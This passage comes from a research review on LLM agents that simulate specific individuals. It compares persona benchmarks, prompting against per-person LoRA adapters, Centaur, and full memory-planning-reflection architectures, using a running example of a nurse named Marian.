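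Neither study shows how high a perfect agent would score. Some clicks are nearly random, and a shopper can't repeat a session without having already done it, so the scores can't be adjusted for how consistently a person repeats their own actions (test-retest agreement). The models also read a simplified version of the page's code, while the customers saw photographs and layout. Lu and colleagues suggest giving credit for searches with the same meaning, counting purchases more heavily than stray clicks, or comparing the overall mix of actions. Comparing the mix would avoid penalizing an agent for failing to predict a random click, but it would again reward an agent that matches shoppers in general without matching the individual. Lu and colleagues think such agents may already be useful for finding problems with a website, but not for tasks that need an exact match to individuals.

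### Recognising a reply and writing one

*TwinVoice* tests whether a model can imitate a particular person's writing. It covers 2,000 users of a Chinese microblog site, 2,500 cases from Telegram chats in several languages, and 1,187 speeches by characters in eight novels. The model reads a short history, typically 15 earlier posts or 30 chat messages, and then a new post or message that needs a reply.

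The benchmark uses the same material for a closed task and an open one. In the closed task, the model picks the real reply from four candidates, so guessing gets 25%. In the open task, it writes its own reply, which GPT-5 then judges in two ways. GPT-5 compares it with the three wrong candidates and picks the reply that best fits the person, and it also rates from 1 to 5 how close the reply is to the real one in opinion, logic and style. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

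| Source | Picks the real reply | Judge prefers the model's own reply | Closeness to the real reply (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microblog | 53.9% | 37.5% | 2.67 |
| Telegram | 84.4% | 52.9% | 1.67 |
| Novels | 90.2% | 53.4% | 2.02 |

Writing a person's messages is much harder than recognising them. On Telegram, the model identified the real message more than four times out of five, but the judge rated the messages it wrote close to the bottom of the scale. A builder who saw only the multiple-choice score would greatly overestimate how well an agent could text Marian's sister.

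The high score on Telegram may also be partly an artefact. *TwinVoice* describes the wrong options there both as real messages from similar conversations and as messages that GPT-5 generated. If GPT-5 wrote them, a model could find the real message by recognising human writing. The microblog task is a better test because its wrong options are other users' genuine replies. But the researchers chose cases in which the real reply resembled the person's earlier posts more than the wrong options did, which makes people look more predictable than they are.

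Three human annotators answered 50 of the microblog questions. They got 64% right on average and 66% by majority vote, compared with 60% for GPT-5. The majority vote beat GPT-5 by only three questions, so GPT-5 did about as well as a careful stranger. The *Individual Turing Test* found, using one volunteer's messages, that people who know the writer are stricter judges than strangers.

Across all three sources, the models were best at matching a person's choice of words and opinions, and worst at matching their tone and remembering what they had said. Writing Marian's text requires both of the weaker abilities, because it must be as curt as she is with her sister and mention the gate.

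### When one action leads to the next

Simulating a person's Saturday, unlike a single text message, takes a sequence of actions, and an early mistake can spoil the rest. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,001 chains of 10 to 20 decisions, each following the main character of one novel or biography. The model reads a profile, a summary of the story and the current situation, then picks the character's next action from four options. Another language model wrote the wrong options so that each fits the situation but suggests a different personality.

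The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, chose correctly 57% of the time. The characters come from books, so the test doesn't measure how well a model would simulate a private individual. All models did better on older books, probably because their training data contained more text from and about those books.

In the normal version of the test, the researchers corrected the history after every step, so each question came with what the character had really done. Accuracy then stayed between 40% and 44% throughout a 20-step chain. When they left the model's own choices in the history instead, average accuracy fell from 52.8% to 42.0%. Treating its own mistakes as facts about the character lowered the model's accuracy, while the length of the chain had little effect by itself.

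Both shopping studies also give the model the shopper's real earlier actions at every step, so their percentages measure how well an agent does when it is corrected after each mistake. An agent shopping on its own would not get these corrections.

A short calculation gives an idea of the problem. Suppose an agent matches the person at each step with probability 0.8, and the steps are independent of one another. The probability that ten steps in a row all match is

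0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. To have an even chance of getting all ten right, the agent would need an accuracy of about 93% per step.

Real steps aren't independent. A mistake usually makes the next one more likely, because it puts the agent in a situation the person never faced. Suppose the agent's accuracy is 0.8 until its first mistake and 0.6 afterward. The chance of a perfect 10-step run is still 11%, because accuracy drops only after a mistake, but the expected number of matching steps falls from 8 to about 6.9.

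Some people and days are also easier to predict than others, so the agent's correct steps bunch together in the easy sequences. If its accuracy is 0.95 on half of its sequences and 0.65 on the other half, the average is still 0.8, but the chance of a perfect ten-step run becomes (0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰) ÷ 2, or about 31%.

Not every mismatch between the agent and the person matters. If the agent has Marian mend the gate at ten and she really does it at eleven, the rest of the day can still turn out the same. If the agent leaves out the repair, it will fill her morning with things she didn't do.

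### Tests of believability

The tests above compare an agent's output with what a particular person or character did. Many other tests measure only whether the behaviour is convincing. In their review, Chen and colleagues distinguish *external alignment*, which compares an agent with human behaviour or other outside evidence, from *internal consistency*, which compares its behaviour with its own profile. Internal consistency is among the three most common kinds of measure for agents that simulate individuals, but external alignment is not.

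*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests how believably a language model can play a blogger from a written profile. A language model first turned 681,000 posts by more than 19,000 bloggers into 1,000 profiles, with the private details replaced. For each test, one model invents a scene to suit the profile, the model under test plays the blogger, and another model plays two or three supporting characters. Three judge models then rate the performance on eight scales, such as emotional expression, personality and immersion. If they disagree strongly, a fourth model reads their arguments and decides the score. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 3.90, and the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 3.09.

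This ranks models by how well they play a part, which is what a game developer needs to know. It can't show whether the real blogger would have behaved that way, because the blogger never took part in the scene. An agent playing Marian could score well with the efficient Saturday that a general assistant would plan for her, because that plan fits her profile.

### An assistant playing a person

Developers train most chat models to be helpful, thorough and polite, and the training still shows when the model plays somebody else. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models that play the human user in conversations with an AI assistant. The simulated user represents the general public, so the study doesn't test how well a model matches one person. But the failures it measures would be just as damaging in an agent of Marian.

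In one test, the simulated user asks the assistant a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who asked because she didn't know couldn't supply it, but GPT-4o, told to play the user, slipped back into the assistant's role and gave an answer in about 61% of 2,000 cases. When the assistant instead proposed a different subject, GPT-4o went along with it 29% of the time.

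GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation when the real user had. Its messages were so polished that an AI-text detector rated them 3% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real users' messages. The model wrote this way even though the researchers had told it to spread its request over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typing mistakes.

For comparison, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations. It stayed in the user's role in 94% of the quiz cases, and the detector rated its messages 80% likely to be human. A GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the trained model did. This difference matters to anyone who relies on the simulation, because the polite GPT-4o user had been making the assistant's tasks easier.

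In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant against different simulated users and had 283 participants compare the results. Training with a model that role-played a user brought no measurable improvement, as participants preferred the trained assistant to the original only 51% of the time. They preferred it 58% of the time when the simulator had been trained on real users' messages. Giving the role-playing model a personality, such as impatience, helped on an automated test but did not close the gap with the simulator trained on real messages.

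The problem would appear as soon as the garage owner said he couldn't take Marian's car until Monday. An agent with an assistant's habits would thank him and book Monday, whereas Marian would remind him that he has known the family for forty years.

A related failure is too little variety between runs. Naous and colleagues simulated each request several times. With GPT-4o as the user, conversations lasted 4.0 to 5.4 turns, and two conversations about the same request shared much of their wording. With the trained model, they lasted 2.1 to 6.7 turns and shared far fewer words.

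The usual fix for too little variety is to make the model's choices more random, but that is right only if the person varies too. Naous and colleagues were imitating a crowd, in which nearly everyone writes differently. Marian, by contrast, may answer every second message from her sister with "ok x". To set the right amount of variety for her, a builder would need several of her replies to similar messages.

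Low variety may also help explain why the shopping models never left. In OPeRA, human shoppers left at only about 4% of steps, so an agent that always takes the most likely action will almost never leave, even if it estimates the chance of leaving correctly each time. Both shopping studies attribute the problem to the models' training to complete tasks, which fits their tendency to buy. The two explanations are compatible, and recording the models' probabilities at each step could show how much each contributes.

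### What people say and what they do

Most profiles consist of what people say about themselves, and people don't always act the way they say they do. Marian may tell an interviewer that she compares prices and reads reviews, then buy the first kettle that can arrive tomorrow. An agent that relies on that description will match her questionnaire answers but choose a different kettle from the one she buys.

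There is little evidence on this gap. OPeRA's profiles included the shoppers' own accounts of their habits, but these did not help the models predict exact actions. The accounts may have been poor guides to behaviour, or the models may have been unable to apply them to a particular page. The interviews also hardly improved predictions in Park and colleagues' games with real money.

Like people, agents can act differently from how they describe themselves. *What Limits LLM-based Human Simulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which an agent described itself as extraverted on a questionnaire but behaved more like an introvert in conversation. This inconsistency comes from the model, so it would match the inconsistency of a real person only by coincidence.

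An accurate agent of Marian has to be inconsistent in the way that she is, so making it consistent would not solve the problem. It should say that it compares prices and then not do so, even though this would lower its score on a measure of internal consistency. To test the gap between words and actions properly, a researcher needs to know what the person says she does, what she does, and what the agent says and does. Survey benchmarks compare only the statements and the shopping benchmarks only the actions, but OPeRA has both for the same 51 people. A researcher could withhold a person's answers about her shopping habits, have the agent answer the same questions, and then have it shop.

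## Should the person be described in the prompt or trained into the model?

Most agents include the person's profile in the prompt for every request and use the same model parameters whoever they simulate. A builder can instead change the parameters by training the model. Models trained on real users' messages played a user far better than models that were only instructed to act like one, so training on Marian's own messages and answers might also improve a simulation of her.

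A builder can also combine the two routes by training a model on the answers of a thousand strangers and describing Marian in the prompt. Another option is to train a small set of extra parameters on Marian alone, or to share one set among people who resemble her.

### Low-rank adapters

Nearly all of this training uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W₀, unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices A and B:

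W = W₀ + s × A × B

Here s sets the strength of the correction. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A and B are each 64 numbers wide (a *rank* of 64), training sets only 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many. The corrections for all the matrices are stored in a separate file called an *adapter*. A server can therefore keep one copy of the base model, load Marian's adapter when a message for her arrives, then switch to somebody else's.

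### Training on other people's answers

Park and colleagues combined training with prompting. They divided their 1,052 participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with an adapter trained on the other four, about 840 people. Each training example was an ordinary prompt containing one participant's interview and survey answers, minus a block of up to 30 answers that the model had to predict. The model had therefore been trained to predict hundreds of other people's answers to a survey question before it predicted a new participant's answer.

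| Model | What it knew about the participant | Trained on other participants | Survey answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and survey answers | Yes | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and survey answers | No | 72.8% |
| Decision trees, with no language model | Survey answers and demographics | Yes | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and survey answers | No | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Demographics | Yes | 62.2% |
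| Claude Opus 5.5 | Demographics | No | 60.4% |

With the same profile, training raised Qwen's accuracy by 6.2 points. Replacing the five demographic facts in the profile with the interview and survey answers raised the trained model's accuracy by 13 points, about twice as much. With demographics alone, the trained model was only 2.9 points more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, achieved more than half of the 6.2-point gain without training.

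The improvement was largest on questions with ordered options, where Qwen rose from 57.6% to 65.8%. On yes-or-no questions, it rose from 82.5% to 86.1%. Training probably taught the model how people use each scale, such as how rarely they pick the last option.

Training also closed a median of 69.3% of the gaps on the eight distortions, compared with 53.5% for prompting Claude Opus 5.5. The trained model did not exaggerate experimental effects overall, with a median ratio of 1.0 compared with 4.9 for the prompted agents. But it had trained on other participants' results in the same five experiments, and for one of the five it predicted no effect.

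In the games with real money, the trained model had the lowest error so far, 0.24, by giving nearly everyone the same answer. On average it sent 90% of the money in the trust game and put 90% into the public pot, well above the participants' 68% and 74%. If a model guesses the same amount for everyone, its average error is lowest when that amount is the median choice, which can be far from the mean if many people give everything. So the lower error doesn't show that the model could tell a generous player from a selfish one.

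### Where training made individuals harder to predict

Ahn and colleagues examined two other fine-tuned models and found nearly the opposite. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers in Twin-2K-500 and tested it on the mega-study. Toubia and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1-mini on 500 records from the same dataset.

| Measure | Mega-study, before and after training | Twin-2K-500, before and after training |
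|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points of variance | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |
| Correlation between the agents' and the people's average answers | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Average error in those averages, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |

In the mega-study, training raised the spread of the agents' answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the agents answered less alike. But the added variety didn't match the differences between the people they simulated, and the agents' average answers moved further from the human averages. An error of 20.3 points is about 1.2 steps on a seven-point scale.

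A little algebra shows why more variety can do harm. Suppose that an agent's averages are correct, that people's deviations from the average have a spread of 1, that the agent's predicted deviations have a spread of s, and that the two correlate at r. Then

mean squared error = 1 + s² − 2rs

Predicting the average answer for everyone gives s = 0 and an error of 1. With a weak correlation of r = 0.2, the error is 1.14 when the spread s is 0.63 and 1.49 when it is 0.93. An agent whose answers vary as much as people's do beats the average answer only if r is above 0.5. The error is smallest when s equals r, so an agent whose predictions correlate weakly with people's answers should vary its predictions very little. A trained model could therefore predict the right number of objectors to closing the high street but be wrong about which nurses object.

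### How both results can hold

The most important difference is the training data. Park and colleagues trained on the test questions, using other people's answers. That teaches the model both the usual answer to each question and which facts in a profile go with which answer. GPT-4.1 was trained only on the Twin-2K-500 questions, which didn't show how a person's record relates to the new topics in the mega-study.

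The training format also differed. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of all the Twin-2K-500 questions with the answers blank, followed by the same list with the answers filled in. The model had no information about the participant when it predicted the first answer, and only the preceding answers when it predicted each later one. This rewards producing a believable completed questionnaire, whereas the test required the model to read a finished record and apply it to something new. The trained model also followed instructions less well, and the researchers had to change their prompts to get answers in a consistent format.

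The second column of the table fits this account less well. The GPT-4.1-mini model's predictions cover 1,557 people, roughly the dataset's 2,058 participants minus the 500 in the training set. The model may therefore have been trained on other people's answers to the test questions and still failed. If so, access to those answers is not enough, and the training method matters too. An ordinary regression that learned from other participants' answers did much better on the same dataset.

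A larger project allows a cleaner comparison, because the same model faced both old and new studies. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained open models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in the SocSci210 experiments, as Deng and colleagues recount. On studies absent from the training, the models matched the distribution of human answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o did, according to Kinzinger and Hartmann. Ahn and colleagues then scored the Qwen version on individuals, using de-meaned R²:

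| Model | Studies used in training | New studies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to reproduce people's answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| The same model, trained to prefer the real answer over a wrong one | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with no training on these studies | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Training helped the models tell people apart on familiar studies but not on new ones, even though the same project had improved the overall distributions of answers on the new studies. A model can learn how Americans in general answer a new kind of question without learning how individual Americans differ in their answers.

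### An adapter for each person

Training can focus on one person instead of sharing what it learns across people. The simplest method, called OPPU (one adapter per user), trains a shared adapter on everyone and then adds a private one for each person. Its drawbacks are that each private adapter has millions of parameters and each person supplies very little data to train them.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, reduced the private part for people who answer surveys:

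1. Train one shared adapter on all respondents' answers.
2. Split it mathematically into 64 directions, each with a strength. A direction picks out one pattern in the text and the change the model should make in response.
3. For each person, keep the directions and train only a table of 64 × 64 numbers, which sets how strongly the directions apply and how they mix.
4. Add one small extra correction for whatever the shared directions can't express.

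A variant called Aplaud+ compresses the table further and needs 96,263 numbers per person in each layer of the model, compared with 5.2 million for a full private adapter. Training on only 20 to 40 answers from each person takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. The results table gives the share of correct answers with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, as the base. GPT-5 was given only a profile or the five earlier answers most relevant to the question, with no further training.

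| Survey | Shared adapter | Full private adapter | Aplaud+ | GPT-5, profile | GPT-5, five earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and leadership | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| Trust in science | 70.7% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Family and relationships | 56.8% | 63.7% | 65.4% | 49.5% | 61.7% |
| Economic inequality | 47.1% | 49.3% | 49.9% | 45.7% | 52.1% |
| General Social Survey | 43.4% | 43.2% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 51.1% |

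Aplaud+, a small model with a few private parameters, beat GPT-5 on three of the five surveys, which is impressive, and lost on the other two. But GPT-5 saw only five of a person's answers, and all 20 to 40 would easily have fitted in the prompt. Giving both methods all the answers would have been fairer to prompting. On the General Social Survey, another kind of shared adapter with no private parameters reached 56.5%, about ten points more than Aplaud+.

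Private adapters seem better for imitating how somebody writes. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of five volunteers on about 1,000 messages the volunteer had sent to role-playing chatbots. They wrote no profile, so the adapter had to learn the person's tone and habits from the messages. They also marked where the volunteer had ended a conversation, so the adapter could learn when to stop.

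A judge model then saw a real message and a simulated one and guessed which was real. It picked the private adapters' message 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. It picked the message from a model prompted with instructions and a written profile 24.2% of the time. A second judge rated how well each message fitted the volunteer's earlier ones, and gave the adapters 77.6 out of 100 and the prompted model 61.7. The prompted model was DeepSeek V4 Flash while the adapters used a Qwen model, so part of the gap may come from the base model. However, the first judge almost never picked messages from the Qwen model without its adapter.

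An adapter trained on Marian's texts might learn habits that a profile describes badly, such as how she leaves out greetings and changes the subject. It would still need the memory for information about the gate.

### How much of an adapter is personal?

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, tested how much of a private adapter is specific to its user. They identified output directions that some users' adapters had in common. Thirty-two directions, 0.8% of those available, accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. Random directions accounted for less than 1%. Much of what each adapter learned was therefore the same across users, probably how to do the task.

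Their own system, LINEUP, puts nearly everything into components shared across people. A person's history selects the relevant components, the current question adjusts their weights, and only eight numbers are trained for each person. LINEUP did better than every alternative, including adapters with 4.19 million parameters per person, on all 12 measures across six tasks such as choosing categories and predicting ratings. Eight numbers can't store details such as the drives to the chemist, and they work only because the system also reads the person's history with each request. This makes LINEUP partly a form of prompting.

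People can also share adapters. In a small test with invented users, *SimGuide* (2026) compares ten private adapters with three shared ones for work, family and health, and lets a small classifier choose among the three. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct text, the private adapters scored 0.279 and the shared ones about 0.306, although the classifier chose wrongly 28% of the time. With so little data per person, pooling the data worked better than training a private adapter for each user. *Personas within Parameters* (2025) uses one adapter for each group of similar users of a recommendation system, and reports that small models trained this way match or beat larger untrained ones. A group adapter is a compromise for Marian, though, because it would make the simulation of her more like the other cycling nurses.

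### Data, cost, updating and deletion

Prompting works with even a single sentence about the chemist, whereas training usually needs many examples before the model applies a fact to questions worded differently. The private adapters above were trained on from 20 survey answers to 1,000 messages per person.

Shared training needs no extra data from Marian, but it needs other people's answers to the questions that matter. Park and colleagues used the decision trees to measure how many people's answers it takes. With 25 people's answers to a question, the trees got 57.6% right, which is worse than always giving the most common answer. They needed 200 people to reach 69.8%, about the level of the prompted interview agents. The study's second round cost 12 cents per answer, so 200 answers to one question would cost $24. With that many answers, a researcher already has a good estimate of the average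 answer and needs agents only for the people who weren't asked.

Small adapters keep running costs down. Prompting sends the whole profile with every request, and so does Park and colleagues' trained model, which therefore needs both training and long prompts. An adapter that holds the person in its parameters can work with short prompts, but it has to be stored. A full private adapter for Mistral-7B has about 168 million parameters, which take up 336 megabytes at two bytes each, or 336 terabytes for a million customers. Aplaud+, by comparison, needs about 6 megabytes per person.

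A description of a person is much easier to update in a prompt than in an adapter. If Marian's mother moves in next door to the chemist, the builder adds a line to the profile and the next answer can reflect it. In an adapter, the old answers have shaped the numbers, and there is no record of which numbers came from the Friday trips, so the builder has to train again on corrected data. An adapter also fits only the base model it was trained on, while a transcript from 2024 worked in 2026 with a model that didn't exist at the time of the interview. A builder can train a closed model only if its owner offers that as a service.

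A builder who prompts can forget a participant by deleting her file. If an adapter trained on 840 people has learned from her answers, the only sure way to remove their influence is to train a new one without her. Anyone who has promised participants to honour deletion requests for decades should consider this before training on their interviews. Deleting a private adapter is simple, but in *Aplaud* the shared first stage has also learned from the person's answers. Sui and colleagues avoid this by keeping the people they simulate out of the shared training, so deleting a person's history and the eight numbers is enough, but this doesn't work for the people whose data trained the shared components.

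### Unfamiliar questions and Centaur

The results so far suggest that training helps most on questions other people have already answered, and earlier work on the General Social Survey points the same way. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) describes a model by Kim and Lee that predicted missing answers well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey. Training on a wide enough range of behaviour might fix this by leaving few questions unfamiliar.

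Centaur is the best-known attempt. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced it as a model that can predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Its makers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The data record each participant's choices one by one, so the model can learn about a person from her earlier choices in the same experiment. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that Centaur predicted new participants better and generalised to new tasks.

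In their mega-study, Peng and colleagues tested Centaur as a base for digital twins and compared it with the original Llama model. They ran both models with and without a summary of the person's record, using a summary because long prompts made Centaur perform worse. Centaur was more accurate than Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. Adding the summary improved the correlation across people for both Centaur and Llama, so Centaur still benefited from information about the individual despite what it had learned about people in general.

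The researchers suggest several reasons for the weak result. Centaur was trained on single questions but now received many at once, the new studies may have been very unlike its training data, and it had never been trained to use a description of a person. GPT-4.1 was also a stronger model to begin with. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) supports this last explanation with results from fourteen models of the same type, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Size made little difference on experiments like those in the training data, but larger models did better on unfamiliar ones.

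A good score on familiar experiments may therefore be a poor guide to performance on new ones, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging a fine-tuned model requires examining its training data. Centaur's data also lack rich profiles like those of Park and colleagues, which matter for simulating individuals. Training on many kinds of tasks, with a full profile in every example, would combine what the two projects did separately. The test would then have to use both new people and new questions.

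## Do the four parts work better together?

The simplest agent answers a question with one model call, whether the information about the person is in the prompt or in the model's parameters. A four-part agent makes many calls, which can be expensive. Running the 25 characters of the 2023 village for two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. For an agent of Marian, the extra parts are worth paying for only if they make it more like her.

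### The village test

The best-known evidence for the full design is the evaluation in *Generative Agents*. At the end of the two game days, the researchers interviewed the characters about themselves and their memories, plans, reactions to surprises and reflections. To test reactions, for example, they asked, "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?"

Each question got five answers, one from the full system, three from reduced versions and one from a hired worker. The worker had watched a replay of the character's life and read its memories before answering in its voice. A hundred evaluators each watched a replay too, and ranked the five answers to one question from each area by how believable they were. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games.

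| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Human writers | 22.95 |
| Without memory, planning or reflection | 21.21 |

With TrueSkill's usual settings, and ignoring ties, these ratings mean that an evaluator would prefer the full system to the version without reflection about 69% of the time, and to the version without memory, planning or reflection about 93% of the time. *Generative Agents* also describes the second gap as eight standard deviations, but this exaggerates how much better the answers were, because the gap is divided by the uncertainty of the ratings, which shrinks as more people vote.

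All the versions answered questions after the same two days, which the full system had produced. The researchers think the true gaps are larger because the reduced versions never simulated a day on their own. But the questions favoured the full system, since a character without access to its memories can't know who is running for mayor.

The bigger problem for simulating individuals is that none of the village's characters is based on a real person, so the evaluators could judge only believability. The human writers ranked fourth, with no statistically significant difference between them and the model that had no memory. They were online workers, not skilled authors, but their result still makes it hard to treat a high believability rating as evidence that an agent resembles a human.

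### One prompt and real people

The best-known study of real individuals, by Park and colleagues, left out most of these parts and used one prompt containing the person's material. It did not compare this with a four-part version, so the results show that an agent can do well on a survey without the other parts, but not whether those parts would have helped.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, tested two of the parts separately. They had a model predict 1,768 answers that 188 people gave in the second half of their user research interviews, which an AI had conducted. The model received either what the participant had said earlier or a note of about 100 words that a model had written from it. When given the note, the model either answered once or, as a simple form of deliberation, wrote three answers and merged them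 into a fourth. Another model graded each prediction against the real answer, and the researchers rescaled its four grades to run from 0 to 1.

One call with the full earlier record scored higher than every version with a note. It scored 0.025 higher than a single answer from the better kind of note. Merging three answers lowered the score for that note by 0.012. Both differences are less than a tenth of a grade, and merging changed the grade in only 296 of the 1,768 cases. Overall scores were about a quarter of the maximum, so no version was good at predicting what people would say in their own words.

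In a further test with 300 other people, the team compared memory systems that could pass on only about 100 words. Picking the participant's own sentences by simple word matching scored 0.273, and Mem0, the store that a model edits as it goes, scored 0.255. A more elaborate design, in which the model wrote its own search queries and received up to twice as much text, scored 0.264, which was not reliably different from word matching. At several text lengths, keeping the most recent sentences worked about as well as searching for relevant ones.

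These interviews were short, with a full record of at most 12,000 characters (roughly 2,000 words), and no agent had to update its memory with new information. A model did the grading, and no human raters checked it. Within those limits the result makes sense, because a note or a merged answer, like an invented memory, can't add any information about the person.

A planning step has the same limitation, unless the builder supplies evidence of how the person decides. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* tried this with 100 participants from Twin-2K-500. For each person, a model wrote a description of how they handle uncertainty, how patient they are and what mistakes they make on reasoning tests. Adding this description to the background profile raised accuracy by 0.34 points with one small OpenAI model and 0.08 with another, neither gain statistically significant. A description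 of what the person values and how they spend raised accuracy by 1.19 and 1.46 points, almost entirely on questions about buying a product at a given price. That description drew partly on what the person had said they would pay for other things, which is similar to what those questions asked.

### A four-part agent at the office

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, compared agents that had all four parts with real people at work. They put 11 cameras in a shared office for a week and sorted what everyone did into six activities, such as working at a computer, talking and having a meal. Five workers were there long enough to simulate, for about four days each. Each worker's agent had a description, short-term and long-term memory, a day plan it could revise, and actions it could take within a model of the office.

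The researchers kept the architecture the same and changed what the agents knew. In the last two versions, they also changed how the agents chose their next activity. The distance in the table is 0 when the agent divides its time exactly as the worker did. The last column shows how much one person's days differ from each other.

| What the agent had | Distance from the worker's use of time | Activity switches per day, compared with real days (26.7) | Variation between days (real: 0.097) |
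|---|---|---|---|
| A name and pronouns | 0.21 | 13.0 too few | 0.058 |
| A description by the worker | 0.24 | 10.8 too few | 0.043 |
| A description with habits inferred from the recordings | 0.19 | 15.0 too few | 0.064 |
| A description and two recorded days | 0.22 | 13.4 too few | 0.044 |
| A description, with the next activity drawn from the worker's habits | 0.010 | 38.0 too many | 0.018 |
| Inferred habits, with the next activity chosen from both the model's and the statistical suggestions | 0.010 | 32.3 too many | 0.026 |

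The agent with only a name and pronouns did about as well as the agent with a description the worker had written, so having all four parts did not ensure that the profile influenced behaviour. Using statistics on the worker's habits to choose the next activity, instead of letting the model choose, almost eliminated the error in time use but split the day into more than twice as many pieces. Much of that improvement was built in, because the statistics came from the same days the researchers used for scoring. The results are also rough because the study covered five people in one office.

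Cheng and colleagues did not vary the quality of the day plan, so their study can't show what planning contributed. No study yet seems to have removed profile, memory and planning one at a time from agents that simulate real people and checked every version against those people.

Researchers have run many such removal tests on other kinds of agent, and the most important part varies. In *CitySim* (2025), which simulates residents of a city, removing the persona sharply lowered human-likeness scores on every measure. In *PersonaForge* (2026), which simulates users talking to an AI system, memory was the only part whose removal had several significant effects, because the traits, flaws and behaviour settings could stand in for one another. Lin and colleagues also found memory the most important addition to their digital twin, but they leave a long trial with real users to future work. In *PersonaAgent*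 (2025), an assistant that adapts to its user, removing the action part hurt performance on all four tasks. These results can help a builder decide what to test first, but they don't measure how closely an agent matches one particular person.

### How errors pass between parts

The parts use each other's output, so a mistake in one can spread. Suppose Marian's profile omits the trips to the chemist. The model treats her as a typical cyclist who votes Labour and predicts that she wants the high street closed to cars. Reflection saves this as a memory. On Saturday the planning step retrieves it and sends her to a residents' meeting in support of the closure, where she signs a petition. The log now holds a belief, a plan and a signature that are consistent with each other but all come from one guess. With a single prompt, the guess would have spoiled only one answer.

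The village had milder cases. Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, a book by the eighteenth-century economist of the same name. The model had filled a gap in her memory with its general knowledge. Another character, Tom, retrieved his plan to discuss the election at Isabella's party but not the conversation in which he had heard about the party, so he was unsure whether there was one.

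A good part can also make things worse if it gets poor input. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (2026) tested an assistant that searches a user's history for evidence, reasons about it and combines the results. Removing the search lowered the overall score from 78.8 to 70.5, while removing the reasoning lowered it only to 76.3. The paper suggests that reasoning without reliable evidence may do harm. Too much input is also a risk. In *Where Reliability Lives* (2026), an agent that stored every fact it observed became much less able to act over seven simulated days. The experiment removed several filters at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

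The last link is between plan and action. Marian might plan to ring the shop and ask them to hold a kettle until Monday. If the simulated shop offers only "buy" and "leave", the harness has to pick one, and either choice misrepresents her. If it records "leave", the agent may later reflect on this and conclude that she didn't want the kettle. The office study has a milder version of this problem, because finishing a report and looking for another job are both recorded as "use computer".

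Language models don't reliably detect when a plan has failed. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) had task agents predict the result of an action before taking it. Llama-8B, a small model, predicted that 86% of the impossible actions would succeed. For attempts to move an object it wasn't holding, it predicted success 95% of the time. Larger models may be better at this, but the harness can avoid the problem by recording what the environment returned instead of what the model predicted. It should also keep the failed plan in memory, because the person being simulated would remember what they had wanted to do.

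### Staying the same person

Over a long run, small errors can add up to a different character. Isabella received many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and refused few of them. As a result, she eventually said she was very interested in English literature. The researchers suspect this happened because the model was trained to be cooperative. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) cites analyses in which personas drifted towards an average identity as the text in the context window grew. For Marian, that would mean drifting back towards a typical nurse, despite the profile that set her apart.

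One remedy is to keep the agent's identity outside ordinary memory. In *ID-RAG* (2025), the harness stores an agent's beliefs, traits and values in a separate graph and consults it when the agent acts. In simulations of a mayoral election, these agents stayed closer to their personas than agents with the 2023 design. Training may help too. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic debates, the average change in how recognisable a speaker was fell from 0.128 with prompting alone to 0.080 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better in 12 of 18 comparisons.

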